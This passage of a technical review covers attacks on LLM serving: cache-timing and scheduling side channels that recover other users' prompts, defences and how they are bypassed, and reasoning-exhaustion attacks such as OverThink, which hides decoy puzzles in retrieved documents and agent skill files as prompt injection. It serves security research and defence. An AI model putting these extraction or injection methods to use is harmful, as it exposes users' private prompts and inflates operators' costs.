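The attacker used a small language model, trained on system prompts similar to the target, to generate likely next tokens. The attacker timed each candidate ten times alongside a prompt that was almost certain to miss the cache. Between measurements, the attacker sent unrelated requests to clear the cache, which took about five seconds. This method detected 99% of one-token hits and misclassified 0.3% of misses as hits.

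The full attack recovered tokens with 89% accuracy, using an average of 5.57 guesses and 111 requests per token. But 89% accuracy per token doesn't recover 89% of prompts. If the chance of success is the same for every token, the chance of recovering 20 in a row is

0.89²⁰ ≈ 10%.

The results on whole prompts were therefore modest. Across the more successful half of 200 targets, the attack recovered an average of 11.6 tokens. The best result was 81 tokens, which took 10,260 requests. Song and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the model that suggested tokens, so a better model could recover more. Gu and colleagues considered the attack unlikely to threaten real services at the time, because it needed a nearby server, a way to clear the cache and knowledge of what the prompts were like.

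Song and colleagues also attacked a semantic cache, which stores whole answers and reuses them for questions with a similar meaning. A hit returns an answer in milliseconds instead of seconds, and the attacker doesn't have to match the victim's wording. They tested whether the attack could detect that someone had asked about a particular person with a particular illness. One request detected 81% of these questions, and five differently worded requests detected 95%. With five requests, however, the attack gave a false alarm for 15% of the victim's questions about the same person with a different illness.

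### PromptPeek: watching the order of replies

PromptPeek, an attack by Wu and colleagues, relies on the order of replies rather than on measuring tiny delays. It exploits a scheduling rule in SGLang that moves a waiting request forward if more of its opening is already in the cache. The attacker sends guesses for the next token between two groups of dummy requests. A correct guess matches one more cached token than a wrong one, so it keeps its place between the dummies, while the wrong guesses move to the back of the queue.

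The researchers ran SGLang on a single graphics processor with the model Llama 2 13B. They report a 95% success rate when the attacker knew nothing about the prompt, but they count partial recovery as success and average the rates for three collections of prompts. The share of complete recoveries varied widely:

| Type of prompt | Prompts tested | Fully recovered | Partly recovered | Guesses per token |
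|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill-in-the-blank templates | 180 | 56 | 102 | 212 |
| Instructions to play a role | 153 | 120 | 33 | 126 |
| Short tasks | 1,000 | 899 | 101 | 172 |

More than 90% of tokens took fewer than ten guesses, but a few unusual ones raised the average. In a question about the Frankish Kingdom, the token "Frank" took 4,093 guesses without background knowledge and 24 with it.

The counts exclude the dummy requests. The server processed up to 16 requests at once, and the attacker needed more than 16 dummies on each side of the guesses, or at least 34 per round. Sending many guesses per round reduces this overhead, but the attack would still produce a lot of suspicious traffic.

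Knowing the template makes the attack much more dangerous. Wu and colleagues used a prompt that asks for a fitness plan and has blanks for gender, age, weight and height. An attacker who knew the rest of the prompt could recover all four values with 60 guesses. Across the three collections, the attack succeeded 99% of the time when the attacker knew the template, and 98% of the time when the attacker knew the user's input and was trying to recover the template.

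PromptPeek works only if the victim's text stays in the cache during the attack. In tests, it recovered nearly whole prompts when up to 200 people were using the server. It recovered less when there were more users because their requests filled the memory. Wu and colleagues didn't test a public cloud service, where the attacker's requests might go to a different machine from the victim's.

### Why larger blocks are harder to guess

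Both attacks depend on testing one token at a time. If a cache matches only whole blocks, the attacker has to guess every unknown token in a block before seeing a hit.

Suppose an attacker wants to recover 48 tokens and has narrowed each one down to ten possibilities. With a block size of B, the maximum number of guesses is

(48 ÷ B) × 10ᴮ.

| Tokens per block | Maximum number of guesses |
|---|---|
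| 1 | 480 |
| 2 | 2,400 |
| 4 | 120,000 |
| 16 | 30,000,000,000,000,000 |

At 1,000 guesses per second, the guesses in the last row would take almost a million years. The number of guesses grows linearly with prompt length but exponentially with block size, because each extra token in a block multiplies the number of possible blocks by ten.

Real text is more predictable than this example. Song and colleagues simulated their attack with minimum matches of one to four tokens, allowing at most 80 guesses at each position. With a four-token minimum, the attack still recovered 49% of tokens, down from 91.5% with a one-token minimum, while the average number of requests per token rose from 215 to 471. Larger blocks also produce larger timing differences, so the attacker needs fewer measurements to recognise a hit.

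Block size offers little protection when the attacker already knows most of a block. If 14 of a block's 16 tokens come from a public form and the other two name one of 500 illnesses, the attacker needs at most 500 guesses. Song and colleagues note that another attack, InputSnatch, can extract 16-token blocks from vLLM only when the attacker knows the template.

Many commercial services also set a minimum length for cached text. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports minimums of 256 and 1,024 tokens. With a minimum of 1,024, an attacker can't test a short private question on its own, because the service never caches it. For a longer prompt, the attacker must get at least the first 1,024 tokens right to see any hit.

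AI agents weaken this protection because they often put long public instructions before the user's request. Sun and colleagues examined 17 sets of instructions from the coding agents Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode. Each contained between 1,559 and 8,794 tokens that an attacker could reproduce exactly, enough to exceed the minimum before the private text began.

### When customers share a batch

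A server can leak one customer's prompt to another even without a shared cache. In *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) exploited the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together.

A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only some of them for each token. The attack targets a design in which each expert selects a fixed number of tokens from the whole batch and drops the rest, so one customer's tokens can displace another's.

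The attacker fills most of an expert's places and submits a guess for the victim's next token. If the guess is right and the text before it matches, the guess and the victim's token have equal priority, and their order in the batch decides which one gets the last place. The attacker swaps the order and checks whether the model's output for the guess changes. The attack doesn't need to measure time because the leak is in the attacker's own output.

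The attack works only if the attacker has a complete copy of the model, controls the order of requests in the batch and can repeatedly get the victim's request into the same batch. Yona and colleagues tested it on only the first two layers of Mixtral, modified to use the vulnerable design. They also rounded some of the model's numbers to make ties more likely. The secrets were common English words, which the attacker guessed one character at a time from 26 letters and a space. The attack recovered 996 of 1,000 words, using about 100 requests to the target model per character and many more calculations on the attacker's copy. The experiment shows that batching can leak text, but it is far from an attack on a working service.

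### Separating the caches

The simplest fix is to give each user a separate cache, as Gu and colleagues recommend, so that users can't learn anything from each other's cache hits. They expect this to keep much of the speed benefit because different users' prompts rarely share long openings. That assumption is weaker for agents with long standard instructions, and proposals such as *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) are designed to keep some sharing.

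The largest providers separate caches by customer, though not always by individual user. OpenAI separates them by organisation, according to Sun and colleagues. Anthropic separates them by workspace, a subdivision of an organisation, but only by organisation when customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud. Gu and colleagues detected no caching in Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in 2024. Gemini now reuses some text automatically and lets customers create caches.

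Separating caches by organisation still allows employees to test whether a colleague has sent a particular prompt. Gu and colleagues give the example of a chief executive with access to business data that other employees should not see. A company can reduce this risk by putting groups of employees in separate organisations.

Operators who run their own servers have to keep customers' caches separate themselves. vLLM lets each request include a salt, an extra value that it adds when computing the first block's hash. Each later hash depends on the one before, so a different salt changes them all, and two requests can share blocks only if their salts match. An operator can give each customer a different secret salt, or give one salt to a team whose members trust each other. The operator must set the salt from its own record of who sent the request, because an attacker who can send requests with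 a victim's salt can detect hits in the victim's cache.

### Many customers behind one account

Giving each account its own cache doesn't protect people who reach a model through the same account. When an application sends all its users' requests to a provider through its own account, the provider treats those users as a single customer and lets them share a cache.

Song and colleagues demonstrated this problem with a document-summarising application they built on DeepSeek's public service. The attacker had 200 documents of about 12,000 to 24,000 tokens and wanted to know which ones another user had uploaded. By sending each document once and timing the answer, the attacker identified them with 89% accuracy and a 5% false-alarm rate. DeepSeek's separation of accounts didn't help, because the application sent both users' requests through the same account. An attacker could use this method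 to find out, for example, that a law firm was studying a particular company's merger documents.

Resellers create the same problem on a larger scale. Services such as OpenRouter give customers access to many providers' models through one account. In August 2026, Sun and colleagues reported tests of OpenRouter and of five open-source gateways, which are programs companies use to run similar services themselves. None of the gateways gave each customer a separate provider account by default.

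The researchers tested each gateway with four requests. Customer A sent a long random text, customer B sent the same text, A repeated it, and B sent a different one. They didn't need to measure time because the providers reported how many tokens came from the cache. With OpenAI, the counts were

0, 1,408, 1,408, 0.

The second number shows that B read from the cache that A had filled, and the last shows that an unrelated text didn't produce a hit. All five gateways leaked this way with both OpenAI and Anthropic when their customers shared a provider account.

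On OpenRouter, Sun and colleagues considered 28 widely used commercial models and found leaks between customers for 12 of them. One model showed no leak on the route they tested, 11 gave inconclusive results, and they didn't test the other four. On one route, one customer's request hit another's cached text in all five trials when OpenRouter supplied the provider account, and in none when each customer supplied their own. A hit shows that some OpenRouter customer sent the text, but not which one.

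They also recovered unknown text on one commercial route, in a restricted test where the secret was eight words, each chosen from the same four possibilities. The attack identified all eight. Sun and colleagues found that this kind of extraction depends on conditions such as stable routing, exact cache counts and a large enough budget. A provider may change any of these for reasons unrelated to security, so a reseller can't rely on their absence for protection.

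A large reseller can't easily solve the problem by opening more accounts, because OpenAI doesn't let customers simply buy extra organisations and Anthropic allows at most 100 workspaces per organisation. The reseller could instead attach a different label to each customer's requests and have the provider use it to separate the cache, much like a salt in vLLM. At one provider, different labels stopped the leak in all five trials, but the provider's documentation didn't promise they would work as a security barrier.

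Every service between the customer and the provider must also preserve the label. In one gateway, the connection to Grok kept customers separate, but the general connection for OpenAI-style requests passed on a shared label and leaked information between customers. When a request passes through two resellers, the second can undo the first one's separation by replacing the customer's label with its own.

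## Whether a provider can share a cache and hide the hits

Keeping customers' caches separate stops them from detecting each other's prompts, but the provider must then recompute text that many of them send. Several research groups have looked for ways to share one cache without revealing the hits. In November 2026, Bowen Sun and Chaowei Xiao of Johns Hopkins University showed in *Where the Savings Go* that disguising a hit isn't enough, because the hit also speeds up the requests waiting behind it.

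### What separate caches cost

How much performance a provider loses by separating customers' caches depends on how much text the customers have in common and how busy the server is. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found up to 30% reuse between different users in real collections of prompts.

*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) simulated 64 customers whose requests to a Llama 3 8B server all began with the same text. At eight requests per second, the time to first token was 88 milliseconds with separate caches and 86 with a shared one. At 16 requests per second, near the server's limit, it was 1,858 milliseconds with separate caches and 542 with a shared one. With separate caches, requests queued because the server had to process the same opening text for one customer after another.

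The effect on capacity follows a simple formula:

capacity with sharing ÷ capacity with separation = 1 + (repeated work ÷ other work).

In another of Yan and Zhang's tests, a shared cache let the server handle about 1.6 times as many requests, so repeated work added about 60% to the load without sharing. The prompts in both tests had a lot of text in common, which increases the work repeated when caches are separate.

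### Four ways to keep sharing

SafeKV treats new text as private and shares it only after a detector classifies it as harmless. The detector first applies rules covering 34 categories of sensitive information, then uses a small language model, and sends any cases still in doubt to the main model.

SafeKV's code is not public, so Pennas and colleagues built their own version to compare with their system, CacheSolidarity. Their version of SafeKV protected an average of 96.95% of prompts across four public collections, but it missed indirect clues such as "I pick up insulin weekly". The small model needed 1.8 seconds on average to check a prompt, and in most tests it competed with the main model for the same graphics processor. SafeKV performed much better when the small model had its own processor. Because Pennas and colleagues were testing a rival system, these results may understate SafeKV's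 performance.

CacheSolidarity records which customer first sent each block of tokens, without analysing the text. When a second customer reuses that text, it flags the last block the two customers share. From then on, other customers can reuse text up to the flag but not beyond it, unless they sent the next block themselves.

Suppose Ana and Ben fill in the same long form with their own names. Ben's request reuses the form's opening from the cache, so CacheSolidarity flags the point where the two requests start to differ. An attacker who then sends the form with Ana's name gets the opening from the cache but not the name, so a correct guess gets a response no faster than a wrong one.

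CacheSolidarity still can't protect a secret in the first block, or stop an attacker who is the first to reuse the text and guesses correctly on the first try. Pennas and colleagues report that it protected 96.12% of prompts, with up to 70% more cache reuse and 30% lower latency than separate caches. An operator can let it switch off protection when hits and misses take about the same time, as they often do on a busy server.

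KVGov, a 2026 proposal by T. C. Addagada, adds random delays. *Where the Savings Go* reports that noise with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds stopped a simulated version of PromptPeek in which a hit took 5 milliseconds and a miss took 50. KVGov also has rules about what customers may share. For example, it can share a common template between customers and apply a customer's own salt from the point where the request departs from the template.

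Mirage delays replies only when someone seems to be guessing a prompt. Recovering an unknown prompt takes many guesses, so Mirage counts how many new continuations of the same opening each account has tried. By default, the first continuation goes through at full speed, and a second soon afterwards triggers the delay. The server still uses the cache, but the gateway, which passes replies to customers, holds the first token until enough time has passed for nearly all recent cache misses to have produced theirs. It delays the rest of the reply by the same amount. If several guesses arrive together, it also shuffles the order of the replies, which defeats attacks like PromptPeek.

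On a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Mirage reduced the success rate of Song and colleagues' timing attack from 92.4% to 0.2%. With Llama 3 8B, an ordinary first request for sensitive text took 150 milliseconds, while the same request during an attack took 418 milliseconds.

Mirage can misclassify popular requests as an attacker's guesses. When all customers shared one count, it delayed 93% of legitimate requests in a stress test. Keeping a separate count for each account reduced this to zero in a simulation, but would give an attacker one undelayed guess with every new account.

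### Where the saved time goes

The papers that proposed these defences measured the leak by comparing a cache hit with a cache miss. Sun and Xiao instead examined the requests further back in the queue.

A model server processes a limited number of tokens in each step. It usually takes requests in order of arrival, and it starts the next step as soon as the last one ends. Suppose an attacker sends a probe, a request containing the text to test, followed by three unrelated requests, A, B and C. The probe takes two steps if the text is new but only one if another customer has recently sent it. Each of the other requests takes one step.

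| Step | Text not in the cache | Text in the cache |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probe | Probe |
| 2 | Probe | A |
| 3 | A | B |
| 4 | B | C |
| 5 | C | |

Now suppose the provider disguises the hit by holding the probe's reply until the end of step 2. The probe's reply then arrives at the same time whether it hits or misses, but A, B and C each still finish a full step early. The attacker can detect the hit from the timing of A, B and C alone, even though none of them contains the text in question.

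Sun and Xiao confirmed this on a vLLM server running Llama 3.1 8B. When the probe reused 1,024 tokens, all 16 requests behind it finished 68 or 69 milliseconds earlier. Because the server works in steps, a small saving can also produce a larger one for later requests. A hit on a single block of 16 tokens moved most of them a full step earlier, about 156 milliseconds, while the probe's own reply time barely changed.

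The attacker in *Where the Savings Go* puts short requests before and after the probe and counts the steps in which they finish. This works better than measuring the total delay, which depends heavily on what other customers are doing.

### How much one test reveals

Sun and Xiao measure success by the one-shot advantage, which is the attacker's hit rate minus the false-alarm rate when the attacker tests each text only once:

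advantage = P(answer "cached" | cached) − P(answer "cached" | not cached).

Guessing gives an advantage of 0 and perfect detection gives 1. An attacker who detects 99% of cached texts and wrongly reports 1% of uncached texts as cached has an advantage of 0.98.

Sun and Xiao replayed a recording of requests from Microsoft's Azure cloud as realistic background traffic. At up to half the server's capacity, the attack's advantage was at least 0.98 for texts of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens. An attacker who timed only the probe had an advantage of at most 0.19 for the 1,024-token text at a quarter and half of capacity. In their first run, the attack was less reliable for 256-token texts because of a flaw in its design. They corrected the flaw and then repeated the new experiment without changing any settings.

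The attack also produced only one false alarm in 782 tests of texts that were not in the cache. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, Sun and Xiao calculate that if one in 100 tested texts is in the cache, at least 62% of positive answers would be right. If only one in 1,000 is, that minimum falls to 14%. The attack is therefore best suited to someone who already has a short list of likely texts.

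In one experiment, a victim asked questions of a system that adds relevant passages from a collection of articles to the prompt. Such an attacker might want to know which passage was added, because it hints at what the victim asked. The attacker knew when the victim asked and had four candidate passages. The attack picked the right one 97% of the time on an idle server and 85% of the time at half capacity, compared with 25% for guessing.

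### What noise and selective sharing leave exposed

Random delays don't hide the shift well because the attacker can average them out. If the attacker compares two groups of k replies, the noise in the difference between their averages is

σ × √(2/k),

where σ is the standard deviation of the delay added to each reply. With KVGov's 20 milliseconds and eight replies per group, this is 10 milliseconds, much less than the 68-millisecond shift from a 1,024-token hit.

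Sun and Xiao added KVGov's noise to their recordings. An attacker who accounted for the regular rhythm of the steps still had an advantage of at least 0.987 at loads up to half capacity. On an idle server, random delays had to average about 9 to 16 times the shift to cut the advantage to 0.1. These delays added 0.15 to 4.9 seconds to every reply, which would cancel much of the benefit of caching.

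Selective sharing has a different weakness, because it leaves timing unchanged for the cached text that customers still share. Sun and Xiao did not run SafeKV, but they point out that an attacker can still detect text that SafeKV's detector has cleared. Even if a public document contains nothing sensitive, the fact that someone is consulting it may be private.

They attacked CacheSolidarity after fixing a bug in its public code, and detected the first reuse of another customer's text with an advantage of about 0.98. The flags created a second leak, because a flag left by the victim's request changes how much of a later probe the server can reuse. The attacker could detect this change with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98.

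CacheSolidarity's option to switch off protection on a busy server looks especially risky. The option relies on the assumption that a hit is safe once its own reply time resembles that of a miss, but the requests behind the probe revealed hits under these same conditions. Sun and Xiao could not test the option because the public code does not include it, so they left protection on throughout.

### Any benefit to customers is also a signal

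Sun and Xiao prove that the problem goes beyond these particular designs. Suppose a provider accepts a leakage of ε, meaning that no attacker within the normal rate limits can have a one-shot advantage above ε. If k other accounts have sent a text, the most a customer can gain from sharing it is

R × k × ε,

where R is the range of possible values of the benefit. For example, if replies take between 0 and 1,000 milliseconds, R is 1,000. With ε = 0.01 and k = 5, sharing can make the customer's replies at most 50 milliseconds faster on average. With ε = 0, it can't make them faster at all.

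To see why, suppose one of the k accounts sends a fresh text of the same length instead. This changes the pattern of what the customer observes by at most ε, because otherwise the customer could detect that account's text too well. After k such replacements, the total change is at most kε, and nobody else has sent the text, so the customer gains nothing from sharing. The same limit applies to faster replies, since the customer observes them.

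The limit is strict when few accounts send the text but disappears for very popular text. With ε = 0.01, it allows the full benefit once 100 other accounts have sent the same text. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a useful scheme that shares only text that many accounts send. Sun and Xiao discuss one that starts sharing a text after a secret random number of accounts have sent it. They object that an attacker with enough accounts could deliberately trigger the sharing, then detect the victim's own hit if the attacker knows when the victim will send the text.

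The theorem assumes that customers may time their next requests according to the arrival time and length of replies, but not their content. Otherwise a customer's behaviour could reveal the text even with separate caches. The theorem also covers only customers within the rate limits. Whether a provider could safely pass the savings on to larger customers is still open.

The proof excludes mixture-of-experts models because it assumes that texts of the same length take equally long to process. In these models, the choice of experts depends on the text, so processing times can differ for reasons unrelated to the cache. The attack still worked on one such model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with an advantage of at least 0.948 up to half capacity.

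### Hiding the hits exactly

A provider can hide cache hits completely if it passes none of the time saved on to customers. Sun and Xiao describe a server that runs a simulated copy of its scheduler, in which every hit on another customer's text counts as a miss. The real server skips the cached work but holds each reply until the time the simulation gives. Customers get the same speed as with separate caches, and the provider gets idle time on its graphics processors, which may save energy.

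This construction works for a single server that can control exactly when replies leave. It also requires that a reply never depend on which other requests share its batch, and the version of vLLM used in the experiments did not guarantee this.

The provider can't know exactly how long the skipped work would have taken, so it has to add a margin that covers the longest plausible time. It must add this margin to every step that might contain a hit, because adding it only to real hits would reveal them. Sun and Xiao estimate that on a fully loaded server the margins would add up to the time saved by one 1,024-token hit within 0.4 to 50 seconds, depending on how well the provider can predict the length of a step. If hits were frequent, the added time per hit would be smaller, but the provider would still lose capacity to idle time.

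In a small hardware test, the graphics processor ran faster after sitting idle, so the timing of later work revealed the hit. Releasing each result as soon as it was ready gave an attacker an advantage of 0.98. Holding results for a fixed time with a 5% margin hid the hit in the first test, but a repeat with slightly different calibration still revealed it at a nominal margin of 7%.

### Where the attack fails

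The table shows how the advantage changed with several servers and with a larger model.

| Set-up | Length of text in tokens | At a quarter of capacity | At half of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two servers, requests go where their text is cached | 1,024 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Four servers, requests go where their text is cached | 1,024 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Four servers, requests go there | 4,096 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
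| Four servers take turns, one probe | 1,024 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Four servers take turns, one probe for each server | 1,024 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| One server, 70-billion-parameter model | 4,096 | 0.98 | 0.44 |

Spreading requests evenly over many servers makes a single probe much less useful, but honest customers then miss the cache as often as the attacker does. Sending requests to the server that already holds their text restores the savings, but also restores most of the attack's effectiveness.

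Heavy load helps the victim, as it did with PromptPeek, because older text drops out of the cache. At three-quarters of capacity, the attacker's advantage on a single server ranged from 0.66 to 0.98, and at nine-tenths the attacker's own requests helped to overload the server. This protection isn't dependable, because a provider would remove it by promising to keep text in the cache for longer.

Short texts are harder to detect on servers that process more tokens per step. The attacker's advantage for a 1,024-token text fell to between 0.14 and 0.45 on a graphics processor with a default limit of 8,192 tokens per step, four times the limit in the main experiments. The attacker could detect a single 16-token block only on an idle server.

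The network can also make the attack less accurate. When requests passed through an encrypted relay, the false-alarm rate rose from 0.13% to between 2.5% and 2.9%. At that rate, if one in 100 tested texts is in the cache, only about a quarter of positive results would be correct.

The attack's most important limit is that the attacker must already have the text. A 256-token text is about 190 words, and the attacker must reproduce it exactly from the beginning. The attack can confirm that someone has used a known contract, but it can't reconstruct an unknown prompt word by word. Sun and Xiao did not test a commercial service, and the largest providers already separate their customers' caches. Their results matter most to operators who share a cache on their own servers or are considering replacing separation with one of these defences.

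### Whether Mirage solves the problem

Mirage appeared in the same month as *Where the Savings Go*, and neither paper discusses the other. Mirage doesn't solve the problem Sun and Xiao describe, mainly because it defends against a different attack. Yan and Zhang want to stop someone from recovering an unknown prompt through many guesses. Sun and Xiao's attacker checks for one known text with a single probe, which Mirage doesn't delay by default. Yan and Zhang say they don't claim to hide everything the first guesses reveal.

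A provider can set Mirage to delay even the first request for sensitive text, but legitimate customers then wait 417 milliseconds instead of 150. Mirage leaves the server's scheduling unchanged, so a hit would still let the requests behind it run sooner. Yan and Zhang present this use of the saved time as an advantage.

Sun and Xiao tested an idealised defence of this kind, in which the probe looked exactly like a miss and scheduling stayed the same. The requests behind the probe still gave an attacker an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99 on idle vLLM and SGLang servers. Mirage also runs on SGLang, but Yan and Zhang used a different scheduling rule, so the exact figures may not apply to Mirage.

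Mirage might do better on a service that puts the same protected instructions before every request. The attacker's other requests would then count as new continuations, and Mirage would delay them too. Neither paper tests whether those delays would hide the shift.

Sun and Xiao recommend using salts to keep groups of customers from sharing cache entries, and offering wider sharing only as an explicit option with the leakage stated. The leakage is harmless for some text, such as the same public instructions placed by an operator before every customer's request. An attacker who detects a hit on those instructions learns only that someone is using the service.

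## Resource exhaustion in reasoning models

Resource exhaustion attacks and timing side channels both exploit the fact that the amount of computation a request requires depends on its content. A cache hit, for example, leaks information because it makes one request require less computation than another. In a timing side channel, the attacker measures such differences to learn something, whereas in resource exhaustion the attacker increases the computation required.

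In their survey, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) treat timing side channels and resource exhaustion separately because an attacker can read a timing signal without creating any extra work. The two also need different defences. Holding every reply until a fixed time after the request hides the processing time from an observer, but the server still has to do the work. Doing the same amount of work for every request would stop both attacks, but the service would then use as much computation on a simple factual question as on a difficult proof.

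### From sponge examples to reasoning models

In 2020, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues noted that inputs of the same size can take a neural network very different amounts of time and energy, a finding quoted in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*. They called the slow, energy-intensive inputs sponge examples because they soak up energy. According to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), sponge examples increased energy use and delay by a factor of about 30 on language models whose internals the researchers could see. A single input also increased a commercial translation service's response time from about a millisecond to several seconds.

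An ordinary denial-of-service attack floods a website with traffic, and the site can respond by limiting how many requests it accepts from each visitor. A sponge example gets past such limits because it is one request of normal size.

Reasoning models are especially vulnerable to resource exhaustion because they control how long they reason. They check their steps and backtrack when they find a mistake, which helps with hard problems but also means that harmless-looking text can make them reason for much longer. Attacks on reasoning can do much more damage than disrupting speculative decoding because they can multiply the number of tokens many times over.

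### What the extra thinking costs

Suppose a company runs an assistant on a rented model at hypothetical prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, with reasoning billed as output. A typical request has 2,000 input tokens, 500 reasoning tokens and a 200-token answer. An attack raises the reasoning to 9,000 tokens.

| Part of the request | Normal cost | Cost under attack |
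|---|---|---|
| Input | $0.004 | $0.004 |
| Reasoning | $0.005 | $0.090 |
| Answer | $0.002 | $0.002 |
| Total | $0.011 | $0.096 |

The attack makes the reasoning 18 times as long but the bill only about nine times as large, because the input and the answer cost the same as before. At 100,000 requests a day, the company would pay $9,600 instead of $1,100 if the attack affected every request. If it affected one request in 100, the bill would rise by $85 a day, or about 8%. Security researchers use the term "denial of wallet" for an attack that damages the victim's finances without causing an outage. Costs can build up further when an agent calls its model many times during a task.

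The attack may also affect other users. If the company's model runs on a server that handles 20 requests at once and writes 50 tokens per second for each, a normal request occupies its place for 14 seconds and an attacked one for about three minutes. At full load, the server finishes about 86 normal requests a minute but only six or seven attacked ones, while everyone else waits in the queue. The long requests also fill the server's memory, because the KV cache grows with every token. Gu and colleagues stress that whether this causes a real outage depends on the service's spare capacity and existing limits.

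### OverThink: a puzzle hidden in a document

*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) attacks applications that give a model outside material, such as web pages or code. The attacker places a decoy problem in that material, with instructions that give the model a plausible reason to solve it without discussing it in the answer. The user still gets a normal answer to their question, but the model does a lot of unrelated work in its hidden reasoning. OverThink is a form of prompt injection, but it tries to leave the answer unchanged.

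A problem can make a model generate many reasoning tokens without being hard for people. Across three models, Sudoku puzzles took an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens, compared with 8,923 for problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the best decoys have many small steps that the model can check, since each check can lead it to go back and try again.

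The attack was tested on nine models with three question datasets. FreshQA has general-knowledge questions paired with long Wikipedia articles, SQuAD has questions about short Wikipedia passages, and MuSR has questions that require drawing conclusions from long stories. The table shows the results for OpenAI's o1.

| Questions | Reasoning tokens without decoy | Reasoning tokens with decoy | Increase |
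|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 570 | 7,150 | 13 times |
| SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 | 46 times |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6 times |
| MuSR, object placement | 720 | 7,320 | 10 times |
| MuSR, team allocation | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6 times |

The decoy added between about 6,400 and 7,300 tokens in every row. SQuAD's multiple is so large mainly because o1 normally uses very few reasoning tokens to answer a question about a short passage. An operator estimating the damage should therefore use the number of extra tokens rather than the multiple. At the hypothetical prices above, the 13-fold increase on FreshQA would raise the cost of a request only about fourfold, because the long articles already account for most of that cost.

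Other papers often cite OverThink for slowdowns of 18 times on FreshQA and 46 times on SQuAD, but both figures measure reasoning tokens, not time. On SQuAD, o1 had the largest increase of the nine models, at 46-fold, and Mistral's model had the smallest, at 13-fold. The revised paper no longer gives 18 as its main FreshQA result and instead reports a 13-fold increase for both o1 and Gemini 2.5. The 18 probably comes from a separate test in which the researchers tuned the decoy on o1 and then attacked o1 with it, producing an 18.1-fold increase. The same decoy produced a 12-fold increase on DeepSeek-R1, so an attacker may not need access to the victim's model.

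Tailoring the decoy to each document can make the model reason even more. Kumar and colleagues had a language model propose new versions of the decoy, kept the ones that caused the most reasoning and tied the result to each document's subject. On FreshQA, GPT-5 then used 27.7 times its normal number of reasoning tokens, up from about 6 times. That calculation uses a baseline of 560 tokens, but the table of results lists 640, which would make the increase about 24 times. To tailor the decoy, the attacker must know which document the victim's application will retrieve.

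Accuracy usually stayed about the same. On SQuAD, o1 got every question right with and without the decoy. The largest drop was 14 percentage points, or seven questions out of 50, for Claude 3.7 on the murder mysteries.

The attack also worked on coding agents. A decoy in a skill file, which holds instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task, increased reasoning by a factor of 12.7 for OpenCode, 4.3 for OpenAI's Codex and 2.8 for Claude Code. All the programs the agents wrote still passed their tests. Codex's reasoning grew by only about 600 tokens, but its other output grew by more than 7,000 because it wrote extra files to solve the decoy.

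Newer models have not become more resistant. Under the same attack, Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, produced 3,900 reasoning tokens, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7.

### ReasoningBomb: short prompts that look like hard questions

The attacker in OverThink makes someone else's request expensive, whereas the attacker in *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sends expensive requests directly, using ordinary subscriptions. A subscription typically charges a fixed fee for a certain number of messages, so the provider pays for any extra reasoning.

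Liu and colleagues trained a language model to write short puzzles that cause long reasoning. Scoring a puzzle by running a model on it takes longer as the puzzles improve, and in their test the wait grew from 23 seconds to 191. They therefore trained a small program to predict the length of the reasoning from an open model's internal state just after the model reads the puzzle. Each prediction takes about 0.2 milliseconds. In new pairs of puzzles, the program picked the one with the longer reasoning about 71% of the time, which was accurate enough to guide the training.

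They tested the puzzles on seven open models and three commercial ones (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3). The table gives the average number of tokens the ten models generated for the most effective of three puzzle lengths.

| Prompts | Average tokens generated |
|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 1,158 |
| Common-sense questions (SimpleBench) | 4,267 |
| OverThink prompts | 7,928 |
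| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 11,926 |
| ReasoningBomb puzzles | 18,759 |

According to the abstract, the attack makes models produce six to seven times as many tokens as "benign queries", which matches the average of the first two rows. It produces only 1.6 times as many as ordinary competition mathematics problems. Token counts also varied widely between models, from 2,688 for Kimi-K2, which does not write out separate reasoning, to 30,924 for MiniMax-M2. GPT-5 produced 6,783.

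Liu and colleagues also report an "amplification ratio" of 286.7, which is a different measure from OverThink's multiples. This ratio is the number of tokens the model generates divided by the number in the prompt, so the shortest puzzles, which average 60 tokens, score highest. The non-adversarial competition questions score 96.6.

The two research groups each found the other's attack weaker. Kumar and colleagues report that ReasoningBomb increased o1's reasoning by only 12%, while OverThink is much weaker than ReasoningBomb in the table above. But OverThink did better on GPT-5, with 11,301 tokens. These comparisons don't show which attack is more dangerous, because only OverThink has to preserve the answer to someone else's question.

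ReasoningBomb was very hard to detect in a test by Liu and colleagues, which covered only prompts aimed at Qwen3-32B. They combined a filter for unnatural text with a GPT-4o judge that looked for prompts designed to cause excessive reasoning, and caught 0.2% of the puzzles. Adding a second judge, which read the first 2,000 tokens of the reply, raised this to 1.6%. The same defences flagged 1.1% of the genuine competition questions, so they barely distinguished the attack from real mathematics. The defences caught 10% of the OverThink prompts and all the prompts from two older attacks, Engorgio and AutoDoS.

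Liu and colleagues estimated the effect on other users by simulating a server that handled one request at a time and replacing 10% of its short factual questions with ReasoningBomb puzzles.

| Maximum tokens per reply | Fall in honest requests completed per minute | Computing time used by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 28.5% | 27.4% |
| 8,000 | 34.1% | 43.0% |
| 16,000 | 44.7% | 57.2% |
| 32,000 | 49.8% | 64.3% |

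Long reasoning causes only part of the fall. Replacing a tenth of the honest requests with others that are equally quick to process would still reduce the number of honest requests completed per minute by 10%.

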